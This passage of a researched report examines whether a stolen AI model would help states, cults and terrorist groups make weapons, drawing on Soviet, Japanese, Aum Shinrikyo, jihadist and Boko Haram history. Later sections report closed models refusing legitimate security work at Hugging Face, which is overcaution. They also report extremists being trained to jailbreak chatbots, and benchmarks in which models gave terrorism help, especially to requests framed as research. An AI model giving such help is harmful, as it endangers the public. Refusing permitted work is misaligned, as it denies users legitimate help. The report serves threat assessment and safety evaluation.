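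Secrecy probably raised the number of deaths. The military did not tell local health authorities what they were dealing with, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, and doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release. Police shot stray dogs and officials burned uninspected meat, which fitted the official story but did not help people who had already inhaled spores. Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, reportedly said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. That was thirteen years after the release, longer than international investigators spent on any of the Syrian attacks.

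### Why the weapons stayed in storage

By Alibek's account, the Soviet military planned to use its biological weapons in an all-out war with the United States and its allies, and that war never came. Fear of nuclear retaliation would explain Soviet restraint towards the West, but not in Afghanistan, where Soviet troops spent nine years fighting guerrillas who could not retaliate in kind. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying fungal toxins there and in South-East Asia. Meselson and other scientists argued that the yellow spots offered as evidence were bee droppings, and nobody has confirmed the accusation.

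Soviet leaders had other reasons to hold back in Afghanistan. A confirmed attack would have exposed the whole illegal programme for the sake of a local battle, and disease works slowly and can spread to the attacker's own soldiers. They were less cautious about assassination. In 1978 someone in London killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov by shooting a pellet containing ricin, a toxin from castor beans, into his leg. The Bulgarian secret service almost certainly ordered the killing, with help from the KGB.

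Japan, unlike the Soviet Union, used its biological weapons. During its war in China, the Japanese army's Unit 731 killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments and field-tested the results on Chinese towns. Aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Ningbo in 1940 and Changde in 1941, and soldiers contaminated wells. Estimates of the deaths range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, because epidemics outlasted the attacks and wartime China kept poor records. The attacks also reportedly killed about 1,700 Japanese soldiers. The Japanese army faced an enemy without biological weapons, held its victims in contempt and had no secret treaty violation to hide, so Soviet restraint is weak evidence of what another government would do in Japan's position.

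Whether a state with a stolen AI model would develop a biological weapon is therefore a separate question from whether it would use one. A government might have no intention of releasing a pathogen and still use the model to develop one, as insurance or because it suspects its rivals of doing so. Development is dangerous even if the state never attacks. The accidental release at Sverdlovsk killed sixty-six people in the Soviet Union in peacetime.

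### The insider

The United States learned in 2001 that a legal, defensive programme carries a similar danger. In September and October someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters praised Allah and called for death to America, and some officials at first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

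There are serious doubts about Ivins's guilt. The FBI had spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in Ivins's care, but other people had access to it. In 2011 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence was consistent with that flask as the source but did not prove it. The FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence from Ivins's late nights in the laboratory, his emails and his mental state. Even if the FBI was wrong about Ivins, the culprit may still have been an insider, because only a limited number of laboratories used that strain of anthrax.

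A large programme can face a substantial insider risk even if almost everyone in it is trustworthy. If 5,000 people have access to dangerous agents for 15 years, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing them, the chance that at least one does so is about 53 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a government's good intentions offer little protection against misuse by insiders. A state that gave thousands of scientists an unrestricted copy of a frontier model would be taking the same kind of risk, and its insiders would no longer need to be experts.

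### What the United States alleges now

The U.S. State Department (2025) reviewed how four governments were complying with the BWC during 2024. It accused Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes and made weaker findings about Iran and China.

| Country | US finding | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme that grew out of the Soviet one | Denies it and accuses the United States of illegal work in Ukraine |
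| North Korea | Has an offensive programme, with capabilities dating from at least the 1960s | Denied having biological weapons in 2015; has filed no treaty declaration since 1990 |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research agents for offensive purposes | Has declared only "defensive studies" |
| China | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s; its recent military toxin research raises concerns | Says it complies and never had an active programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* |

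The State Department wrote that the Soviet programme had been "absorbed, not dismantled" by Russia. Its main public evidence is the continuing renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on turning viruses into weapons, and Russia's refusal to open such sites. That is suspicious, but it doesn't establish what happens inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition of the department's report for offering little evidence. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the 2021 edition as "information noise". The United States was badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, but it was right to suspect Sverdlovsk when Moscow was lying and some good scientists disagreed.

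Russia's counter-accusation concerns Ukrainian laboratories that received American money. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry cited material released in June by the US Director of National Intelligence, including a map of laboratories that studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. *Ukraine denies allegations of developing biological weapons* (Butun, 2026) reports Ukraine's reply that these were civilian facilities for public health and veterinary work. The Russian newspaper Kommersant notes that in 2022 the UN Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation. The BWC allows the study of dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, so a map of which laboratories study them can't settle the matter for either country.

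The same uncertainty applies to accidents. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) describes the recent death of a worker at a Russian anti-plague institute, part of a network that also supported the Soviet weapons programme. Nothing links her death to weapons work, and Russia denies that there was a laboratory accident, but the World Health Organization is still asking what killed her and why officials initially monitored nearly 200 of her contacts.

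### What a stolen model would add

Scientists in a mature state programme have their own unpublished results and can watch a colleague perform a difficult procedure. A novice has neither, so a model that explains things patiently and helps find mistakes might transform his chances while barely changing the state's. (AI developers draw a similar line between helping novices and helping experts when they set their safety thresholds.)

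Whether a model helps a state or a novice more depends on how one measures the change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model raises a state programme's chance of making a working weapon from 80 to 85 per cent, and a novice's from 0.1 to 2 per cent. The novice's chance grows twentyfold but by only 1.9 percentage points, while the state's grows by 5. The formula for added harm uses the difference in percentage points, so on this term alone the state gains more. The novice becomes the greater worry only if he is much more likely to attack, especially since a state's weapon might kill many more people.

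Even the Soviet Union needed more than knowledge to build biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that laboratory skill passes from person to person through practice, and that Soviet secrecy obstructed this by keeping teams apart. A model could pass some knowledge between such teams, but it could not give anyone hands-on skill. The need for practice limits a novice more than a state, because a novice starts without trained colleagues, equipment or a safe place to make mistakes.

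A stolen model would help a state most where its own experts are weakest. It might add very little to work on a familiar agent, but if it could suggest designs and interpret experiments, it might save years of work on a new one, provided it was better than the tools the state could get without theft. The U.S. State Department judges that China can probably already use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. North Korea has fewer specialists and less contact with foreign science than Russia, so it could gain more from the same model. If the U.S. assessment is right, Iran keeps the option of turning civilian research into weapons on its leaders' orders, and a model could shorten the time that would take.

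A model might also make a programme harder to discover. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and a few of them were enough to reveal it. A government that could replace many of its scientists with copies of a stolen model would have fewer potential defectors to watch, and the BWC gives inspectors no right to visit the scientists who remained.

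## Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State: groups that sought mass killing

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, spent five years trying to kill large numbers of people with germs and nerve gas. It sprayed its biological weapons around Tokyo within months of deciding to make them, whereas Soviet leaders kept theirs in storage. Aum had money and trained scientists, and the police mostly left it alone. By 2012 its chemical weapons had killed 22 people, while its biological weapons had killed nobody, as far as anyone knows.

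Danzig, Sageman and colleagues give the fullest account of these efforts in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They interviewed former leaders, some on death row, for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They corrected parts of the account in a second edition (2012). The head of the biological programme refused to meet them, so they know less about the germ attacks than about the gas attacks.

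### From yoga studio to nerve gas

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. He preached non-violence at first, and said that 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns could save the world from a coming catastrophe. By the end of 1989 he had 390 monks and nuns, and was already preaching that only Aum's members would be saved. He later decided that they should bring about the catastrophe themselves. He also taught that killing someone burdened with bad karma helped the victim by sparing his soul from hell.

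Aum's first murders were conventional. In 1989 senior members strangled a follower who wanted to leave, then killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that anyone in the leadership hesitated to move from these methods to poison, so the taboo that may have restrained some governments did not restrain Aum. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the turn to mass killing to the parliamentary election of February 1990. Aum spent about $7 million on 25 candidates, none of whom won a seat, and Asahara got 1,783 votes.

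Aum was rarely short of money for long. Full-time members handed over everything they owned, and followers paid thousands of dollars for rituals such as drinking Asahara's blood. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* puts its total membership, including Russia, at about 50,000 and its assets at over $1 billion. The inner circle included Hideo Murai, a physicist who had worked for a steel company; Seiichi Endo, who had abandoned a doctorate in virology; Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry; and Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor.

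### The failed germ attacks

Asahara's first choice was botulinum toxin, a nerve poison made by a soil bacterium. Between March and July 1990, Aum produced 450 tonnes of liquid, by Danzig and colleagues' estimate, and sprayed it 20 to 40 times at targets that included parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but did not become ill. Asahara had meanwhile summoned his followers to a distant island to escape the expected disaster. Aum grew as a result, because about 1,000 people came and many of them became monks and nuns there.

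In 1993 Endo tried to use anthrax as a weapon. He had a harmless strain used in animal vaccines, and colleagues who knew this believed he had made it deadly by genetic engineering. Later analysis of samples indicates that he had not. Aum sprayed a liquid containing the strain from the roof of its building in a Tokyo neighbourhood. Residents complained about the stench, and the police came. Bleek reports that officers took samples but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Several members inhaled the spray without harm. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

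### Matsumoto and Tokyo

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Tsuchiya made 10 to 20 grams of sarin in the summer of 1993, within about a month of setting up his equipment. Murai then ordered the production of 70 tonnes, and Aum built a factory that employed about 100 members and cost an estimated $30 million. The factory never made any finished sarin, and all the sarin Aum used came from small laboratories. When Aum attacked the leader of a rival religious movement in December 1993, the truck carrying the sarin caught fire and the gas nearly killed one of the attackers.

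On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin from an improved truck near the homes of judges in Matsumoto who seemed likely to rule against the group in a lawsuit. The judges survived, but a light wind carried the sarin to neighbouring flats, where it killed eight people and injured 200. Police focused their investigation on a local man who had weedkiller at home.

On 1 January 1995 Japanese media reported traces of sarin production near Aum's main compound, and the group's leaders then destroyed their sarin. Japan had no law against making poison gas, but police planned to raid the compound on 22 March over a kidnapping. Aum found out, and on 18 March its leaders decided to attack the subway lines that served police headquarters. That left the chemists two days to make a new batch from leftover ingredients.

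On the morning of 20 March, five men boarded trains with 11 bags of sarin and punctured eight of them. The sarin was about half as pure as the batch used at Matsumoto. Thirteen people had died by 2012, and a fourteenth died in 2020. The official number of injured is 6,252, but that mostly counts people who claimed compensation. Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. Some of those people had trouble with memory and coordination more than seven years later. Tucker (2000), in *Toxic Terror*, judged that an ordinary bomb would probably have killed more people.

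The threat of arrest did not deter Aum. The coming raid prompted the attack, but also made it much weaker than it would have been with the purer sarin Aum had thrown away. Police had already disrupted Aum by accident in 1990, when they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase and the others, expecting a search, dismantled their weapons facilities.

### Which failures advice could have repaired

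A stolen AI model would have given Aum technical advice as often as it asked. The table sorts the causes of Aum's failures by how much this advice could have helped to fix them.

| Cause | What happened | Could advice have repaired it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Aum mass-produced germs without establishing that they were dangerous | Largely, by exposing the mistake |
| Missing materials | It apparently never had a deadly strain of either bacterium | Hardly |
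| Missing practice | Endo had trained on viruses but worked with bacteria | Only in part |
| Scaling up | Murai tried to turn a laboratory process straight into a factory | In part, though hurried builders also did poor work |
| Delivery | Sprayers leaked and broke, a truck caught fire, and the wind shifted | In part |
| Organisation | Rank counted for more than competence | Only if the leaders listened |
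| Haste | The chemists had two days before the subway attack | No |

Danzig regards practice as the main difference between the two programmes. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said at the study's launch, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). By that account, a model would have helped Endo less than his ignorance suggests, and Tsuchiya would have had little need of one. In chemistry, a model would be more useful to a group that lacked a chemist of Tsuchiya's skill.

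Aum's leaders also ignored good advice, and no AI model could have given them better judgement. An engineer told Murai that the first sarin truck would catch fire, and Murai ordered him to build it anyway. In April 1994 Tsuchiya objected that his superiors had chosen a worse production method than his own, and was scolded. Endo kept his programme through years of failure because he ranked high in the cult. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes much of this to fantastical thinking, self-imposed ideological limits and a capricious leadership. Aum's leaders also looked for uranium in Australia and discussed putting miles-wide mirrors in space to burn people below.

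But a model would have eased one of Aum's organisational problems. Because the programme was secret, Asahara gave the work to whichever trusted followers seemed closest to qualified, and he could not easily get a second opinion. When the anthrax killed nobody, Endo blamed the sprayer and others blamed the bacteria, and no outsider could settle the argument. Aum could have got a second opinion from a stolen model running on its own machines without anyone outside the group knowing.

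Advice might also have saved Aum time, which it badly needed. Danzig and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a terrorist needs days to make a conventional bomb, weeks for a chemical weapon, months for a biological one and years for a nuclear one. Most of the extra time goes on trial and error, which draws complaints from neighbours and visits from police. Nakagawa believed that Aum would have reached mass production of sarin within a few more years. He may have overestimated his old colleagues, since the factory had serious faults. If he was right, a model that shortened the work by a year or two could have helped Aum more than any particular fact it supplied.

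### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda took American warnings about bioterrorism more seriously than Asahara did. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later its deputy leader, wrote in a 1999 memo that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A journalist later found the memo on a computer in Kabul. Al-Qaeda members in Afghanistan tested poison gas on dogs. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biochemistry degree, worked on anthrax there in 2001 but apparently never obtained a deadly strain. The American invasion that autumn ended the work after a few months.

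Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist in November 2001 that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The nuclear claim was almost certainly false, although he had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who sketched a bomb for him. In 2003 a Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling permitting the use of such weapons on American civilians. Zawahiri called off a planned cyanide attack on the New York subway that same year because he had something better in mind, according to the memoir of George Tenet, then director of the CIA. If Tenet's sources were right, al-Qaeda's leaders turned down a poison attack that they thought feasible, perhaps because it would have looked feeble after the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

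Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq worried less about looking weak, and from late 2006 to mid-2007 it packed chlorine, which Iraqis used to treat water, into a series of truck bombs. The blasts killed people, but a CIA officer who led the hunt for the bombers said the chlorine killed no one. Individual jihadists have also tried to make ricin, including men arrested in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, but none of those arrested managed to use it.

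### The Islamic State

The Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch and seized much of Syria and Iraq in 2014. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It held Mosul, including the city's university laboratories, for about three years. Some of its members had worked for Saddam Hussein, including a chemical weapons engineer known as Abu Malik. An American airstrike killed him in January 2015.

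The Islamic State produced chlorine devices and a weak form of mustard agent, a blistering chemical used in the First World War. The IHS Conflict Monitor, a commercial research service, counted at least 52 uses of chemical weapons by the group in Syria and Iraq up to November 2016. Most did little damage, but one of the worst, a rocket attack on the Iraqi town of Taza in March 2016, injured hundreds of people and killed at least one child. By contrast, Assad's sarin attack on Ghouta killed at least several hundred people in one night, by the lowest estimates.

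The Islamic State was under constant air attack for most of the time it held Mosul, so its weak results don't show how far it might have got without those attacks. Its vehicle bombs suggest how much the attacks set it back. According to Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, the group's engineers improved these bombs by trial and error, and the quality fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul because so many of the engineers had died. A stolen model could have replaced only the part of the dead engineers' knowledge that can be written down.

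Aum had years to work undisturbed but relied on a handful of scientists, while the Islamic State had far more people but little chance to work without disruption. A government can provide both the people and the protection from disruption, which is one reason Danzig and colleagues single out state help for a terrorist group as a special danger.

### How rare the attempts have been

After the Tokyo attack, senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those forecasts about 25 years after Aum's attacks. No such mass-casualty attack had happened by then or has happened since.

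The numbers are very small, especially for biological attacks. Derrick Tin and colleagues found 33 from 1970 to 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile from public reports. The attacks killed nine people and injured 806. The database covers more than 200,000 attacks in that period, so about one in 6,000 was biological. Five of the nine deaths came from the 2001 anthrax letters. Most of the injuries came from one case in 1984, when a religious commune in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning, none fatally, to keep voters at home.

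Few of these attackers were trying to kill on a large scale. Writing before the anthrax letters, Rosenau knew of no group except Aum that had tried to do so with biological agents (*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, 2001). Bleek includes the letters and counts only two known non-state attempts to make and spread germs that people would inhale. Such counts miss undetected failures. Nobody noticed Aum's dozens of releases in 1990 at the time, and they would have stayed unknown if the group's later use of sarin had not led to a full investigation.

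Even 50 years without a biological attack that kills at least a hundred people are compatible with a yearly risk of one in 20, as well as with almost no risk. If the chance of such an attack is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of getting through 50 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which stays above 5 per cent as long as *p* is below about 5.8 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the future resembles the past, and people disagree about whether it will in the case of AI.

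### Did these groups lack the will or the ability?

The record can be read as reassuring because hardly any group wants to kill with chemical or biological weapons. Terrorists can kill many people more easily with guns and bombs. Islamic State gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, and one man with two guns killed 49 in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, almost ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. Broekaert and Clarke cite the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, portable and easy to buy. The laboratory work that a chatbot might advise on doesn't fit that description, even though the chatbot itself does. On this view, a better model would mostly improve propaganda and the planning of ordinary attacks. Former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, describe using AI in roughly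 that way.

The other reading is that Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all wanted these weapons but fell short because the work was hard. One can accept that the alarm after 2001 was overblown, and that it helped lead the United States into a disastrous war in Iraq, and still think AI changes the risk. The alarm was premature because the technical barriers were high, and a capable model might lower them.

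Both readings are partly right because they describe different groups. Most terrorists do prefer guns and bombs, but Aum was an exception. Asahara could have bought or made explosives, and Aum did try to manufacture rifles, but he kept returning to poisons and germs for five years despite repeated failures. The Islamic State falls somewhere in between. It used chemicals mainly as one more battlefield weapon and relied on rifles and explosives for its massacres abroad.

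If only a few groups ever resemble Aum, their ability matters a great deal. If Aum, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State count as three serious efforts in about 35 years, and each had a 1 per cent chance of killing thousands, the expected number of successes was 0.03. If a model raised that chance to 10 per cent, the same number of efforts over the next 35 years would yield 0.3. These percentages are invented, and Aum's history suggests that advice alone would not raise the odds that much for a biological weapon, since it supplies neither the strain nor the practical skill. Broekaert and Clarke similarly judge that, for jihadists, AI makes the worst cases more severe but the more likely ones only moderately so.

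A model could also increase the number of attempts, even if it did little to improve their chance of success, because whether a group pursues a weapon can depend on how feasible it seems. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, turned to chemical weapons after his biological ones failed, and al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri became interested in such weapons when he read that they were easy to make.

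## Boko Haram and other extremists who use AI models today

Former members of Boko Haram, whose insurgency in north-east Nigeria has killed more than 35,000 people in 17 years, describe asking commercial chatbots about bombs, drones and raids since 2023. The chatbots apparently serve as outside experts that the group can safely consult about its weapons, which Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Anyone can sign up for these products, so the case suggests how much a violent group can get without stealing a model.

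### What former fighters described

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former Boko Haram members, most of them more than once, in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. She published their accounts in July 2026 in *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. Some interviewees came from the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), the faction loyal to the Islamic State, and others from its rival, JAS. ADF Magazine describes them as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, Premium Times' review of the 93-page study.

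A former ISWAP commander listed three uses of AI: learning to handle guns and make bombs, improving surveillance, and turning ideas for attacks into workable plans. Others mentioned arming drones, using captured weapons, and working out why earlier attacks had failed. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* quotes a fighter whose unit used to send 200 men on a raid and once lost 60 of them. He said they had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough.

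ISWAP often used motorcycles to attack army bases, so the army dug trenches around them. The group then asked a chatbot how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

Foreign members of the Islamic State brought these methods to Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers handed out laptops and paid subscriptions, and taught commanders to jailbreak the models, which means wording requests so that a model answers questions its developer trained it to refuse. JAS members said they had learned from other jihadist contacts. Both factions then set up AI units, which put fighters' questions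 to the models and passed back the answers.

### How far to trust them

Nobody has independently confirmed most of this. Premium Times points out that the study contains no account records or forensic evidence from the AI companies' products. Juelich cautions that she can't tell whether AI made Boko Haram more effective, and can say only that former members believed it did. Some of them may have trusted AI too much to judge this well. One told her that "we believe it knows everything".

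It is also hard to separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the people who introduced them. Experienced foreign fighters who spend days in a camp can teach small-unit tactics without AI. If raids improved after their visits, the cause could be the trainers, the models or 17 years of practice.

Still, there are reasons to take the core of the testimony seriously. Juelich has worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and her 57 interviews let her question most people twice and compare their answers. The accounts also include failures, such as the deaths of the eighteen motorcyclists, which someone inventing a story about a group's clever use of technology would probably leave out.

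In her own article, Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich quotes a former commander who valued AI because "trial and error can kill you". Trial and error also took up most of Aum's time. She also reports that Yemen's Houthi movement used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for a rocket. The Houthis govern much of Yemen, so they resemble a small state more than an extremist cell.

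Evidence about lone attackers comes mostly from the courts. DW reports that security agencies often withhold details of AI use, but an expert told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly include chats in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or for reassurance that an attack is justified. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, keeps a list of such incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help with a real plot or attack, and more than 70 deaths in those attacks. The victims might also have died if the attackers had used a search engine instead.

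### What models will answer

Tech Against Terrorism has also tested how the models respond to requests for help with terrorism. For its July 2026 pilot, it listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of which were open-weight. The testers worded requests with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, or as research. They took one answer to each request and used no follow-up questions or jailbreaks.

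To judge uplift, the testers ran equivalent web searches and graded how much the model added to what a competent person would have found. They fully graded 2,339 answers, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of answers, they began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes a larger test that followed in October.

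| | July 2026 pilot | October 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | More than 130 |
| Main result | About a third of answers gave meaningful uplift | Three in five models failed |
| Models stripped of safeguards | Two models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests | All failed |

The October figure depends on a strict pass mark. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. An attacker may need only one such answer, which is a reason to fail a model for a single lapse among hundreds of requests.

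In the pilot, models complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42 per cent of the same requests presented as research. A user who hides a harmful purpose can therefore get past much of the protection. Since the pilot allowed only one attempt, it probably understates what a persistent user could get, especially one with the training that ISWAP's commanders described.

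Removing the safeguards altogether had the largest effect. In October, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, scored 97 for safety with its refusals intact and about 3 without them. It gave 18 pieces of advice on attacking people with a vehicle, but in 2016 a man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice without any such advice. A low safety score shows that a model will help with harmful requests, but it doesn't measure how capable the model is.

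Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its benchmark does not measure "whether a person could act on" an answer. Someone with good instructions for a bomb still has to buy the ingredients unnoticed, build the bomb without blowing himself up and get it to the target. The pilot's comparison with a web search is also more relevant to a beginner than to Boko Haram, whose bomb-makers have learned things from years of experience that no search would turn up. Under the formula in the first section, we can learn something from the benchmark about whether a model would assist an attempt, but very little about how much the attempt's chance of success would rise.

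Homeland Security News Wire cites another such test. On 18 November the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings in American cities and strikes on the electricity grid. The investigators judged the plans only on paper.

Stronger refusals can also block legitimate work. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that a model without refusals isn't necessarily harmful. When Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models refused to help because its questions looked like an attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead.

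### A laboratory trial with novices

A randomised trial measures uplift much more directly, because it compares people who have a model with similar people who don't. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. They randomly assigned some novices to have access to AI models from mid-2025 and the rest to have only the internet.

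Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. With so few finishers, the difference could easily be chance. A standard approximation puts the true effect of AI anywhere from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would nearly double the success rate, so the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant.

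The trial fits the history of Aum and the Soviet programme, where written knowledge did not replace laboratory practice. The models tested had done well on written biology tests, so the trial also shows that benchmark scores are a poor substitute for trials. But those models are now more than a year old, and later ones may be better at spotting a beginner's mistakes. The trial also did not cover partly trained scientists such as Aum's Endo, who might get more from a model than a complete novice because they could carry out more of its advice.

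### Which attack to expect

Many terrorism researchers expect AI to make familiar attacks easier. In *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Fishman expects simple, targeted violence planned with freely available open models, which are weaker than the best closed ones and get less scrutiny. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that AI can make terrorists more efficient, and that many of the more dramatic fears come from imagining the worst case. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If these researchers are right, AI companies may be concentrating on the wrong attacks. Breaking Defense (2026) urges the companies to give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and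 to hire people who know terrorism.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine testable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack in which AI plays a part. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defined a major event as one that kills or seriously hurts over 50 people or causes losses above $1 billion. He expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

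He reasons that a developer who controls all access to a model can combine every available safeguard, and that the full set, implemented well, is hard to bypass. Attackers will therefore look for a developer who has neglected these safeguards, or for an open model, which they can use as it is, download in uncensored form, or retrain for hundreds or a few thousand dollars. None of these routes requires much AI expertise.

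Casper is more confident about cyberattacks than about biological or chemical attacks. He regards the best closed models of mid-2026 as superhuman at finding software vulnerabilities, whereas there is less open research on biological and chemical terrorism and no major incident to learn from. He mentions suspects connected with an attack in India who consulted models about poisons such as ricin, but asking about ricin is much easier than killing fifty people with it. The first major event he predicts could easily be a cyberattack that does a billion dollars in damage and kills nobody.

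Both forecasts can therefore come true. If a group used an open model to plan a truck bombing that killed a hundred people, the attack could support Fishman's forecast, but it would fall outside the nine predictions because it was not a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The disagreement is about priorities, and the right priorities depend on whether advice from a model leads groups to try weapons they would otherwise have left alone.

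Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", Juelich writes in a passage quoted by The Decoder, although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past. She takes this as a warning. She is also one of Casper's co-authors, so the two works are not independent assessments. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University who has separately studied jihadists' use of AI, told the reporters quoted in Modern Ghana that AI was more likely to improve existing capabilities than to produce new kinds of attack.

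### Would they need a stolen model?

Neither Fishman's forecast nor Casper's requires a stolen model. Fishman's attacker downloads a model for free, and Casper's does the same or tricks a badly protected chatbot. Casper also estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about six months. If that holds, a stolen model mainly gives a violent group capabilities about six months before open models have them, which matters little to people who want to know how to arm a drone or cross a trench.

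The head start could matter more in fields where the newest models have only just become useful. Juelich cites Anthropic research that found models could do some military and intelligence tasks that used to require scarce, highly trained experts. A group that got such a model before armies and police had adapted might do considerable damage in six months.

Biology is the other exception. Theft matters more when the developer's safeguards are stronger. If a closed model already helps people plan bombings, stealing it adds little. But if the developer's monitoring reliably stops dangerous questions about viruses, running a stolen copy would remove an obstacle that jailbreaking can't. The harm would still depend on laboratory skill, which the novices in Hong's trial mostly lacked.

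Boko Haram is unlikely to steal a model itself, and it would struggle to keep sixteen accelerators running in a forest camp. It could more plausibly use a stolen model that someone else runs. The Islamic State's trainers have already brought it laptops and paid accounts, and a sympathiser running a stolen model abroad could similarly give it access over the internet. The camp would need no new equipment, and there would be no company to notice the questions and close the account.

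## North Korea's hackers: a state that steals like a criminal group

North Korea could plausibly steal a frontier AI model itself, whereas Boko Haram would have to get a stolen one from someone else. North Korea's hackers serve in its military intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau. Unlike most governments' hackers, they have spent more than a decade robbing banks, demanding ransoms and stealing cryptocurrency (digital money that people can send to each other without a bank) from exchanges, the companies that trade and store it. Investigators call them the Lazarus Group, and call the team behind the largest thefts TraderTraitor.

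### From a central bank to a crypto exchange

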